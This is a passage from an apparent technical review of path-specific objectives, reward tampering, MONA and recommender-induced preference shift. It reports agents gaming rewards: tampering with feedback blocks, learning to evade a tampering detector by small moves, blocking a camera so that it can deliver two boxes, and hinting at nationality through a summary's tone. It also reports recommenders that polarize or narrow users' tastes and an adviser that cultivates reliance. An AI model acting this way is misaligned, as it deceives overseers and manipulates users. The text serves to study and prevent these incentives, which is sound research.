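A simulator avoids the problem because its noise comes from random numbers, which the designer can save and reuse to run the same user twice. The designer runs the simulation with the default action and records the delicate state at each step. They then restart it with the same random numbers and the action under test, replace the delicate state at each step with the recorded value, and add up the rewards. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and averaging the totals gives the expected value of the objective.

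This gives the correct value for the simulated environment. It may not be correct for real users, because that depends on features of the simulator that no experiment can check. If one company simulated World 1 and another simulated World 2, both simulators would fit all the experimental data perfectly but lead to different recommendations of posts.

Such an error affects which action scores highest, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to change tastes, as long as the assumed course of the delicate state doesn't depend on the action under test. With the wrong simulator, the site may show its users the worse post, but not because of how that post would change their tastes.

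## Choosing what the delicate state is assumed to do

To score an action with the path-specific objective, the designer has to supply a course $\bar{z}$ for the delicate state, to replace the one that the action would really produce. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose this baseline. Here $t$ is the time of the action and $n$ is the number of steps after it:

| Baseline | Assumed delicate state | What the designer needs |
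| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | $\bar{z} \sim p_{\bar{\pi}}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | a trusted policy $\bar{\pi}$ and a simulator of the whole system |
| State | $\bar{z} \sim \hat{p}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself |
| Fixed state | $\bar{z} = z_t$ | a record of the delicate state, and reason to expect little change |

The distribution in the top row comes from running the trusted policy for $n$ steps. It adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions and states that end in a given delicate state. If $x = (s, z)$ stands for the full state, each sequence has the probability

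$$\prod_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \bar{\pi}(a_k \mid x_k)\; p(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, a_k) .$$

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled choice and offer the other two as heuristics for designers who can't simulate the whole system.

Drawing $\bar{z}$ independently from a distribution is easier than working out what the same user would have done under the default action, but it can give a different score. In the example of two worlds that no experiment can distinguish, a third of users return after the new post, and two thirds would have picked up the site's tastes under the default. Independent draws give a chance of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$ that a user meets both conditions. The true figure is 0 in one world and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in the other, so $\tfrac{2}{9}$ is wrong in both.

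### Cats and pandas with opinions frozen

The fixed state is the easiest baseline to apply to the site that shows five posts about cats or pandas. Freezing the user's opinion at "indifferent" gives scores of about 0.66 clicks for five pandas and 0.97 for five cats. A baseline policy of showing only cats gives the same scores, because cat posts don't change opinions. Replacing any panda post with a cat post raises the total, so the agent shows five cats. The site gets about one click fewer per user than the 2.0 it could have had from pandas. The comment that introduced this example, under Armstrong and Gorman's post, describes the agent as coming to "under-invest" in manipulating opinions.

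The calculation uses only the two click rates for users whose opinions the site has not yet changed. A designer could estimate these from each user's response to the first post they see, discarding all later data. The same commenter thinks this would work, but warns that it leaves much less training data and may make the recommendations a lot worse.

### How each baseline can mislead

Assuming that the delicate state stays fixed misleads the agent when that state was going to change anyway. Suppose a popular film will make everyone fond of pandas by tomorrow, whatever the site does. An agent that assumes today's opinions will last has no reason to buy panda photographs today. It observes opinions before each decision, so it will notice the change tomorrow and adapt, but by then it may have no panda photographs to show.

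The designer's choice of when to freeze the state also matters. The formula uses the present value, $z_t$, while Farquhar and colleagues also suggest the initial value, $Z_0$. In the ice cream example, an agent that accidentally barges the person into the river then takes the short path, because the calculation holds the person at their new position. If the position were frozen at its initial value, the short path would still score 0 after the accident, and the agent would go the long way round even though the short path was empty.

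A policy baseline is misleading if the trusted policy changes the delicate state. In one version of the panda example, everyone who sees a panda post becomes fond of pandas. If the trusted policy is an old one that shows only pandas, the calculation assumes that users will be fond of pandas from the second post onwards, whatever the first post is. An agent that chooses all five posts in advance will therefore show a cat first, because a cat is more likely to get the first click, and then four pandas. The calculation gives $0.5 \times (1 + 4) = 2.5$ expected clicks.

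But the site's users have seen no pandas by the second post and are still indifferent, so the site actually gets $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 4 = 1.3$ clicks. Half the users see a panda post and change their opinion. The agent had no incentive to change it, but was relying on a change that it expected to happen anyway.

The rule in a state baseline can go wrong in a similar way. A designer who wants to know how tastes drift by themselves will probably estimate this from records of people already using a recommender. If that recommender pushed people towards pandas, the estimated rule will include the push.

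### Why the baseline must not depend on the action

Farquhar and colleagues require that $\bar{z}$ not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. Otherwise the agent can influence the delicate state used in its score, and the incentive to do so returns.

A programmer can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the site shows two posts, and the programmer calculates a separate reward for each, freezing opinion at the value observed just before that post. Each reward looks safe by itself, but if the agent is trained on their *sum*, a first post about pandas gets credit for the second click. Everyone who stays after that post likes pandas, so two panda posts earn $0.4 \times (1 + 1) = 0.8$. Two cat posts earn 0.75, so the agent shows pandas again. To score the first post correctly, the programmer has to freeze opinion at its value before the *first* post for both rewards, which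 gives two panda posts $0.4 + 0.4^2 = 0.56$.

The robust state can introduce the same mistake. If a rule predicts tastes from how often a user visits, it has to use the number of visits before the action. Otherwise, an action that brings users back more often would also change their assumed tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues write the ordinary objective in the same form as the policy baseline, with the agent's own policy $\pi$ in place of $\bar{\pi}$. Taken literally, that formula does not create an incentive to influence the delicate state, because it draws the state afresh from a distribution that does not depend on the action being scored. The ordinary objective has to use the delicate state that the scored action produces. An agent's own policy can therefore serve as its baseline, provided that the delicate state comes from a separate draw.

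A second requirement, which concerns training rather than incentives, is that the baseline not depend on the agent's current policy. Standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges assume a fixed problem, but a baseline that depends on the policy changes the problem every time the agent learns something. Taylor's paperclip game, in which every definite choice made a different choice look better, is an extreme case.

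### Reward tampering as a choice of baseline

The mechanism that produces an agent's reward is a natural candidate for delicate state. Researchers had proposed several ways to stop agents from tampering with it before anyone defined a delicate MDP. Farquhar and colleagues interpret these proposals as different baselines, which is illuminating but fits some of the proposals better than others.

In **current-reward-function optimisation**, the agent evaluates its plans at step $k$ with the reward function it has then, so it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, where $\Theta_k$ denotes the reward parameters at that step. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a fixed-state baseline.

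This is true of only one of the two versions that Everitt and colleagues analyse. If the reward function changes at step 2, the agent will start pursuing something else at step 2, and an agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent the change. The path runs through its own later behaviour:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3 .$$

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the initial parameters wrongly reward rocks. Such an agent collects rocks and avoids both the parameter tiles and the user who would correct the parameters. Although it evaluates the future with a frozen reward function, it still has an incentive to control the real one.

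The other version plans as if it will keep choosing actions by the present reward function. This freezes the parameters as an input to both its later actions and its rewards, as a fixed-state baseline does. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the parameters and the agent collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, assuming that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the environment and that rewards depend only on states. A path-specific objective doesn't need the first assumption, because it also holds the delicate state fixed as an input to the robust state.

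Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it. They may also get one version unintentionally through their choice of learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

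**Counterfactual reward.** The agent is rewarded according to the reward function that *would* have existed if it had followed some safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the parameters to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

This is a policy baseline, as Farquhar and colleagues say, but with two differences. First, the agent has to infer the hypothetical reward function, and the real one is evidence about it, so Everitt and colleagues can't rule out an incentive to make the real reward function more informative. The path-specific objective avoids this incentive by having the designer calculate the baseline. Second, the safe policy starts at the beginning of the episode rather than at the current decision, so the agent may ignore a real correction if the user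 would not have made it under the safe policy.

(Farquhar and colleagues' summary table gives the assumption behind this proposal as $Z \to S$. Their text has it the right way round: the proposal assumes that this arrow is *absent*.)

An agent that learns its reward function as it acts may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions do not change which reward function it should expect to infer. Counterfactual reward is one way to build such a process. The paper also defines a weaker condition, unriggability, which restricts how the process updates. Without it, an agent may accept a sure loss under every reward function it considers possible in order to push its learning in a convenient direction. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, and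 an agent can sometimes manipulate one by inverting it completely.

The other way to build an uninfluenceable process uses no baseline. A "direct learning" agent tries to maximize what the user really wants and treats everything the user says as evidence about that. It can't change this target, which is a fixed but unknown fact about the user. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Farquhar and colleagues' account covers counterfactual uninfluenceable learning but not direct learning.

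Direct learning replaces the problem of choosing a baseline with the problem of interpreting evidence. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words relate to it, and the designer has to specify that relation. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' simple example, where the agent learns by asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

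### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the agent's own policy as the baseline. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from that policy. It carries out one, $a$, asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. Suppose instead that the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, picking each option half the time. It then presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so the button adds an average of 5 to both ratings. The average rating is 6 for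 working and 5 for pressing the button, so the agent learns to work.

The proof has the same form. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the rating received. Because $a$ alone determines $s'$, and $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average change is

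$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] .$$

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in others. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly what it would have learned without tampering.

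This depends on the tampering adding the same amount to every rating. If the button added 10 only to ratings for questions about the button, pressing it would get an average rating of 5 and working would get 1. The agent's choice of $k$ has no effect on whether anyone presses the button, so the agent would have no incentive to control the rating mechanism, but it would still wrongly learn to press the button.

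Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored in the distance between two movable blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback ever differed from its true value by more than 10. These are the averages over two training runs, using the policy-gradient version of the approval methods:

| What the agent learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
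| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| true rewards, which it can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

They also tried penalizing tampering directly, using a trained detector that lowered the reward and could end the episode. That agent learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

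Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a policy baseline with $\bar{\pi} = \pi$ and a different sample. This is right about the reward mechanism, but the two methods treat the *robust* state quite differently. A path-specific objective calculates what the scored action would lead to, while in decoupled approval nobody carries out the scored action, and the supervisor has to judge its long-term consequences. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor. The baseline also follows the current policy, which violates Farquhar and colleagues' condition for the standard convergence results. Uesato and colleagues had to prove convergence separately for their Q-learning version, and found that the algorithm can converge to tampering without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

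Most of the improvement in the table came before the decoupling. Replacing rewards with approval, and training the agent to maximize only its next rating, reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. The agent still moved the blocks if it came across them, but no longer sought them out.

### MONA: cutting by time step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a method on this kind of short-sightedness. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval score $r^A$, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. Training maximizes the sum of these two for the current step and ignores all later rewards:

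$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \big( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \big) .$$

Their Theorem 3.1 states that when a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward, $s_{i+1}, \ldots, s_T$ and $r_{i+1}, \ldots, r_T$. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them. In the diagram, $s_i$ comes after $a_i$. The proof uses the path criterion. For an ordinary agent, the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$ leads through every later state to a utility node. For a MONA agent, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes, so paths through later states don't reach one. The criterion shows that the diagram admits the remaining incentives, not that every agent has them.

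One experiment uses a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If delivering one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 25 (the step counts are invented), the intended behaviour earns $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$ and the alternative earns $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$. In the experiment, agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent's approval scores came from a policy that delivers a single box. It did not learn to block the camera, because doing so immediately loses it 0.01 and earns no approval.

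A designer could get the same result with a path-specific objective by treating the camera's view as delicate and assuming it always stays clear. In the calculation, the first box would then always end the episode, so blocking the camera would be worthless. But the designer has to realize that the camera needs protecting. MONA doesn't require this, because it removes the incentive to influence every later state. It therefore also removes incentives that the designer may want, such as a recommender's incentive to earn its users' loyalty, unless the overseer restores them through approval.

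What a MONA agent does then depends on what the overseer approves of. With no approval score, the agent on the cat and panda site shows a cat, because a cat scores 0.5 and a panda 0.4. If the overseer knows about the change of opinion and approves of whatever leads to the most clicks over five posts, the agent shows a panda, because opening with a panda scores 2.0 in total and opening with a cat scores at most 1.3. Delicate MDPs allow long-term planning through approved parts of the state, whereas MONA allows it only through the overseer's judgement.

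Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also show how approval can fail when it comes from actual outcomes. A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality matched the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. MONA agents ignored nationality when a monitor rated the summaries. When the approval score instead came from having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the hints. The researchers compare this scheme to decoupled approval. The agent's summary could still affect its score through the frozen copy's decision, so separating the agent from its future self was not enough.

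MONA also can't prevent misbehaviour that pays off within a single step, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to impress the overseer.

### When two variables always change together

All three baselines require an estimate of what would happen if an action had its usual effects on everything except the delicate state. In *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman argue that a learned model may get this estimate wrong in a way that brings the manipulation back. They criticize a fixed-state baseline from Carey and colleagues, in which a recommender predicts clicks from users' original opinions.

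The mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent. In the version with two swords, the opponent's flashy sword changes the player's ranking of the items, but the player's knowledge of the game changes in the same way whichever sword the opponent carries. Freezing the ranking works because nothing else distinguishes the two matches.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is just as good as the longsword but costs more. Players handle a mace differently from a sword, so someone who loses to a mace also learns how to use one. Ranking and knowledge now change together. With invented prices of 10 for the longsword and 30 for the mace, the data look like this:

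| Opponent's weapon | Player has learned to use | Player's ranking | Player spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| longsword | a sword | both equal | 10 |
| mace | a mace | mace is better | 30 |
| mace, with the ranking frozen | a mace | both equal | never observed |

To compare the match with the mace, the agent needs the missing figure in the bottom row. A model in which the ranking determines spending predicts 10, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the mace. A model in which knowledge determines spending fits the data equally well but predicts 30, so an agent using it will choose the mace for every new player, just as it would if nothing had been frozen.

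More data helps only if it includes cases where one of the two variables changes without the other, and those cases may be strange. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are but buys the mace because it looks good. If that artist is the only player in the data whose knowledge changed while the ranking did not, the agent will base its treatment of all its players on the artist's behavior.

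Everitt replied in the comments that the absence of a control incentive on a variable had never meant that the variable was safe. The agent may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, as its newer name is meant to show. The response was that the problem is "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there, and the exchange ended.

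Everitt's reply is a good answer if players buy the mace because they have learned to use one. The changed ranking is then a side effect that earns the agent nothing. But if players buy it because of the changed ranking, and knowledge is wrongly modeled as the cause, the agent's score includes money that it gets only by changing the ranking, which the baseline was supposed to exclude. In the model it optimizes, the agent still has no incentive to influence the ranking, but that does not make the players better off.

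An experiment could sometimes settle which model is right. The company could teach some new players to use a mace without first having them lose to one, and see what they buy. This works only if the lessons don't change the ranking, and Armstrong and Gorman doubt that one can easily change either variable without changing the other, since both partly consist of the player's judgements about swords and maces. A simulator would give the missing figure immediately, but only because its designer had already decided what players do in that situation.

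In their 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues discuss the objection as a problem of stability, because a delicate state that shares information with the utility may change systematically even though the agent has no incentive to change it. They leave such "incentivized side-effects" to future work. Their discussion covers the case Everitt had in mind, but they offer no test a designer could use to detect when the model credits the wrong variable.

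## People's preferences and beliefs as delicate state

In the ice cream environment, the delicate state was one person's position, which had two easily observed values. People's tastes, opinions and habits are harder to define and observe. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on simulated users in an environment from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studies learning systems that change the data they later learn from.

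### A simulated audience

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty and a level of interest in each type of article. At each step the simulator draws a user, favouring types with higher loyalty, and the recommender chooses an article. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article, and each click earns a reward of 1.

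Each recommendation can then change the audience. A click raises that user type's loyalty by 0.03. The user type also becomes more interested in the type of article it was shown, whether or not anyone clicks. The simulator adds 0.003 to $W_{x,a}$, the interest of user type $x$ in article type $a$, and rescales all ten interests so that their squares sum to 1.

Suppose a user type starts out equally interested in all ten topics. Each interest is then 0.316, so any article gets a click about 32% of the time. Showing one topic raises interest in it to 0.319 and slightly lowers interest in the other nine. If the recommender keeps showing that topic, interest in it approaches 1 and the other interests approach 0. The recommender then gets a click almost every time.

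(In Krueger and colleagues' version, the printed equation for clicks is different and would keep even a perfect predictor below 25% accuracy. They report accuracies above 60%, so their program probably scales the interests in some way that the equation omits.)

Two effects from psychology inspired these rules. People tend to find a story more credible if they have seen it before, and they tend to stay with outlets that suit them. Krueger and colleagues call the result "an extremely crude representation of reality". They built drift into the environment, so their experiment tests whether the training method increases it rather than whether it occurs.

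### An incentive that selection reveals

Each recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article a user will choose. After each choice, training adjusts the network to reduce the error in that prediction. Narrowing users' tastes would make later predictions easier, but training does not reward the network for this. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *present* but *hidden*, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not pick it up more often than chance, however long it trained.

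Population-based training can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues run 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the audience. After every ten steps, the program replaces the four least accurate recommenders with copies of the four most accurate. A recommender that happens to have narrowed its audience's tastes tends to be more accurate by then, so the program is more likely to copy it. The program still selects for accuracy, but it now measures accuracy after earlier recommendations have affected the audience.

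In 20 trials, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Accurate recommenders narrow users' tastes however they are trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with population-based training caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. This suggests that only fairly good recommenders can exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

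A simpler test isolates the effect. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with a large population, the agents often cooperated.

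Even without selection, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a particular starting condition. Whenever defecting looked better, the agent defected several times in a row and received −1/2 each time after the first. This lowered its estimate of the value of defecting until the two moves looked about equally good. A method such as MONA, which relies on training an agent to ignore later rewards, therefore needs a check that no other part of the training process brings those rewards back in.

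### Removing the incentive to change tastes

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate state and their loyalties as robust state. Their experiment used 20 environments and 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations at each step and a round of selection every ten steps. They kept the network's ordinary training and changed only the score used to choose which recommenders the program copies.

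The new score counts the clicks that a recommender would get if its users' tastes had followed an assumed course. Farquhar and colleagues tried assuming that tastes stay as they began, that they develop as they would under random recommendations, and that each user's favourite topic strengthens slightly at every step. In each case, a recommender gains no advantage over its competitors by narrowing its users' tastes.

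Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy was about the same, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Loyalties changed at about the same rate as before, as intended.

Tastes still drifted, as they do even under random recommendations. The experiment therefore measures how much selection adds to the drift that any recommender in this environment causes. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ice cream agent a score, but they don't score how good the final tastes are here because they don't know what a good outcome would be.

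The unchanged loyalties deserve more scrutiny than Farquhar and colleagues give them. In Krueger and colleagues' original runs, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender can become more accurate by serving predictable users well and losing everyone else. The path-specific objective leaves this incentive in place because loyalty is in the robust state. Protecting users' tastes does little for those the site has driven away because they were hard to predict. A designer could make loyalty delicate too, but the recommender would then gain nothing by serving people well enough that they come back.

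### Why context swapping increased the drift

Krueger and colleagues proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves every recommender to a new audience after each step. If a recommender narrows its users' tastes, the benefit goes to a competitor, the next recommender to serve that audience. With 20 audiences and selection every ten steps, no recommender serves the same audience twice between rounds of selection.

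In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, Krueger and colleagues found that swapping had no significant effect on drift when combined with population-based training.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that swapping audiences slowed the drift at first but increased it later. A recommender that changes audience at every step learns slowly, and its inaccurate early recommendations are spread over many topics, so tastes change little. But training on many audiences also keeps the network from overfitting to any one of them, which eventually makes it more accurate. Its users' tastes then narrow faster, as they do with any accurate recommender in this experiment.

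Swapping also weakens the incentive without removing it, because each recommender returns to its first audience after 20 steps and can then benefit from what it did there. Another problem is that swapping sends a recommender to an audience that has been developing separately since the beginning, whereas a path-specific objective starts each calculation from the users' present state. Krueger and colleagues concluded that swapping doesn't suit this environment, since the best recommendation for one audience may be wrong for another.

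### Opinions that the click record leaves out

A real recommender usually has only a record of its users' past clicks, which doesn't show why they clicked. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The site has identical records for both of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

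Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden opinions to the causal diagram as a variable. Recommendations can change these opinions, which affect later clicks. In a delicate MDP, this variable would be an unobserved delicate state, and the click record would be robust. The path to reward is again $A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender could increase its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions.

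They classify this as a different problem from reward tampering. The reward function is a fixed rule for counting clicks, and the user's opinions affect which clicks occur, so the recommender is tampering with the environment's transitions. The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden variable has no direct effect on the next state. That assumption fails for a recommender, which could learn nothing from the click record if it did not depend on what users like.

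One remaining remedy is to predict each user's clicks from a frozen model of their preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone knows how to build a detailed enough model, or how to update it when people's preferences change on their own.

A path-specific objective avoids part of this difficulty. It takes the user's present tastes as given, so the designer doesn't have to sort past changes into natural and induced ones. But the designer still has to know what those tastes are, and industrial recommenders, as Kasirzadeh and Evans describe them, generally don't try to estimate tastes separately from the click record.

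**A recommender that polarizes its users.** Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a Q-learning agent on simulated readers of political news. The agent recommends 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each type of source. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's probability of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 0.75. They based this rule on social media research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

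One user, called "strong left", starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other sources. If these chances stayed the same, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the 0.4 to its maximum of 0.75. The agent could show those eight and then 22 left-wing articles, for an expected $8 \times 0.1 + 22 \times 0.75 = 17.3$ clicks.

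The trained agent behaved much like this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out whether the user was left-wing or right-wing, the second quarter mainly showing articles from the opposite side, and the second half mainly showing what the user now wanted. For the centrist, whom it couldn't polarize, it recommended what that user already liked. It followed the same three phases with partisan users who weren't in its training.

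A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can do about as well without tampering, yet training repeatedly produced the policy that tampers. However, about a third of the random articles come from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also polarizes partisan users, and some of its later clicks may depend on that polarization.

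They also count a trained recommender as *exploiting* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is the same kind of comparison that a path-specific objective uses, but it is too broad as a test for manipulation. Suppose a recommender never tries to polarize anyone but has learned that users who have seen many opposing articles tend to want more from their own side. It would meet the definition because it would recommend differently to those users, even though it was only responding to a change in their preferences.

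### Which preferences should count

A recommender that changes people's tastes can end up satisfying the new tastes. Whether it has served those people well depends on which tastes, old or new, are used to judge it, and the models differ in which they use.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They think removing the incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Farquhar and colleagues take a similar view and avoid ranking preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans want recommendations to follow changes that users make for themselves but not changes that the recommender induced. They say this requires researchers to better understand how preferences develop apart from the content people consume.

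Carroll and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) instead penalizes shifts in users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit it with modelling those preferences explicitly and with some progress on separating natural from induced change. Farquhar and colleagues group it with methods that discourage changes to part of the environment, whatever the reason for them. Such a penalty could reduce the drift that remained in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, which a path-specific objective doesn't address. But someone must decide which shifts to penalize, and a delicate state is by definition one where designers have good reason to avoid such decisions.

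### An adviser that cultivates reliance

A system can gain influence over people without changing what they want, if they stop checking what it tells them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only send messages. The state includes the person's reliance, $\varepsilon_t$, which is the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the message recommends with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

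$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades and $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly the message $m_t$ builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval, $q(m_t) + \alpha\varepsilon_t$. The first term depends on the quality of the message. The second is the extra approval the person gives if they already rely on the adviser and so question its answers less. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a *cultivating* message, which builds some reliance but earns $c$ less approval now.

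In Oberman's example, $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, reliance starts at zero and never fades, and a cultivating message has $\eta = 0.01$. One such message costs 0.1 immediately and raises reliance to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the reward in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total gain in a session of $\tau$ rounds is

$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots + 0.95^{\tau-1}).$$

This comes to about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The optimal adviser therefore never cultivates reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. If the relationship never ends, the adviser cultivates reliance for the first 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then gives helpful answers from then on. It stops cultivating because each cultivating message adds less reliance than the one before.

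As in the cats and pandas example, a designer who tested only short sessions would see nothing wrong. Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards that might prevent this.

One way to limit the influence of each message is to forbid it from changing the probabilities of what the person does next by more than the current reliance, $\varepsilon_t$. Every message already satisfies this rule, because a message affects behaviour only when the person follows it. A fixed, stricter limit would not remove the incentive to increase reliance either. A message can make the person more reliant by recommending exactly what they were going to do anyway, which has no immediate effect on their behaviour.

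If something outside the conversation could cap the person's reliance on the adviser, it would limit how much control the person loses in future. It would not undo harm from advice the person has already followed. Unless the cap were very low, the adviser would still gain by cultivating reliance up to it.

Resetting the relationship by ending every session by round 15 removes the incentive, but it also removes continuity that may be useful to the person. In the model, a reset wipes memory and returns reliance to a fixed starting level. This seems doubtful, because the habit of following advice belongs to the person, who keeps their memory after the reset.

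Oberman doesn't use a path-specific objective, but such an objective would remove the adviser's reason to cultivate reliance. If the designer treats reliance as delicate and holds it at its present value when scoring a message, cultivating always scores 0.1 less than answering, however long the session is. To calculate this score, the designer would have to know how much of a person's approval comes from the quality of the answer and how much from reliance, but a rating combines the two.

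The model also assumes that helpful answers don't build reliance, but Oberman's own illustration suggests they do. A driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the route alone. An adviser with no incentive to build reliance would have given the same directions and so had the same effect.

Oberman measures the person's loss by what they wanted at the beginning and leaves changes in what they want to future work. The paper cites Carroll and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) on that problem. For evidence from language models, it cites a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues of targeted manipulation in systems optimized for feedback, and work on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Oberman thinks the incentive to cultivate reliance shows up in practice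 as sycophancy.

### Measuring what people believe

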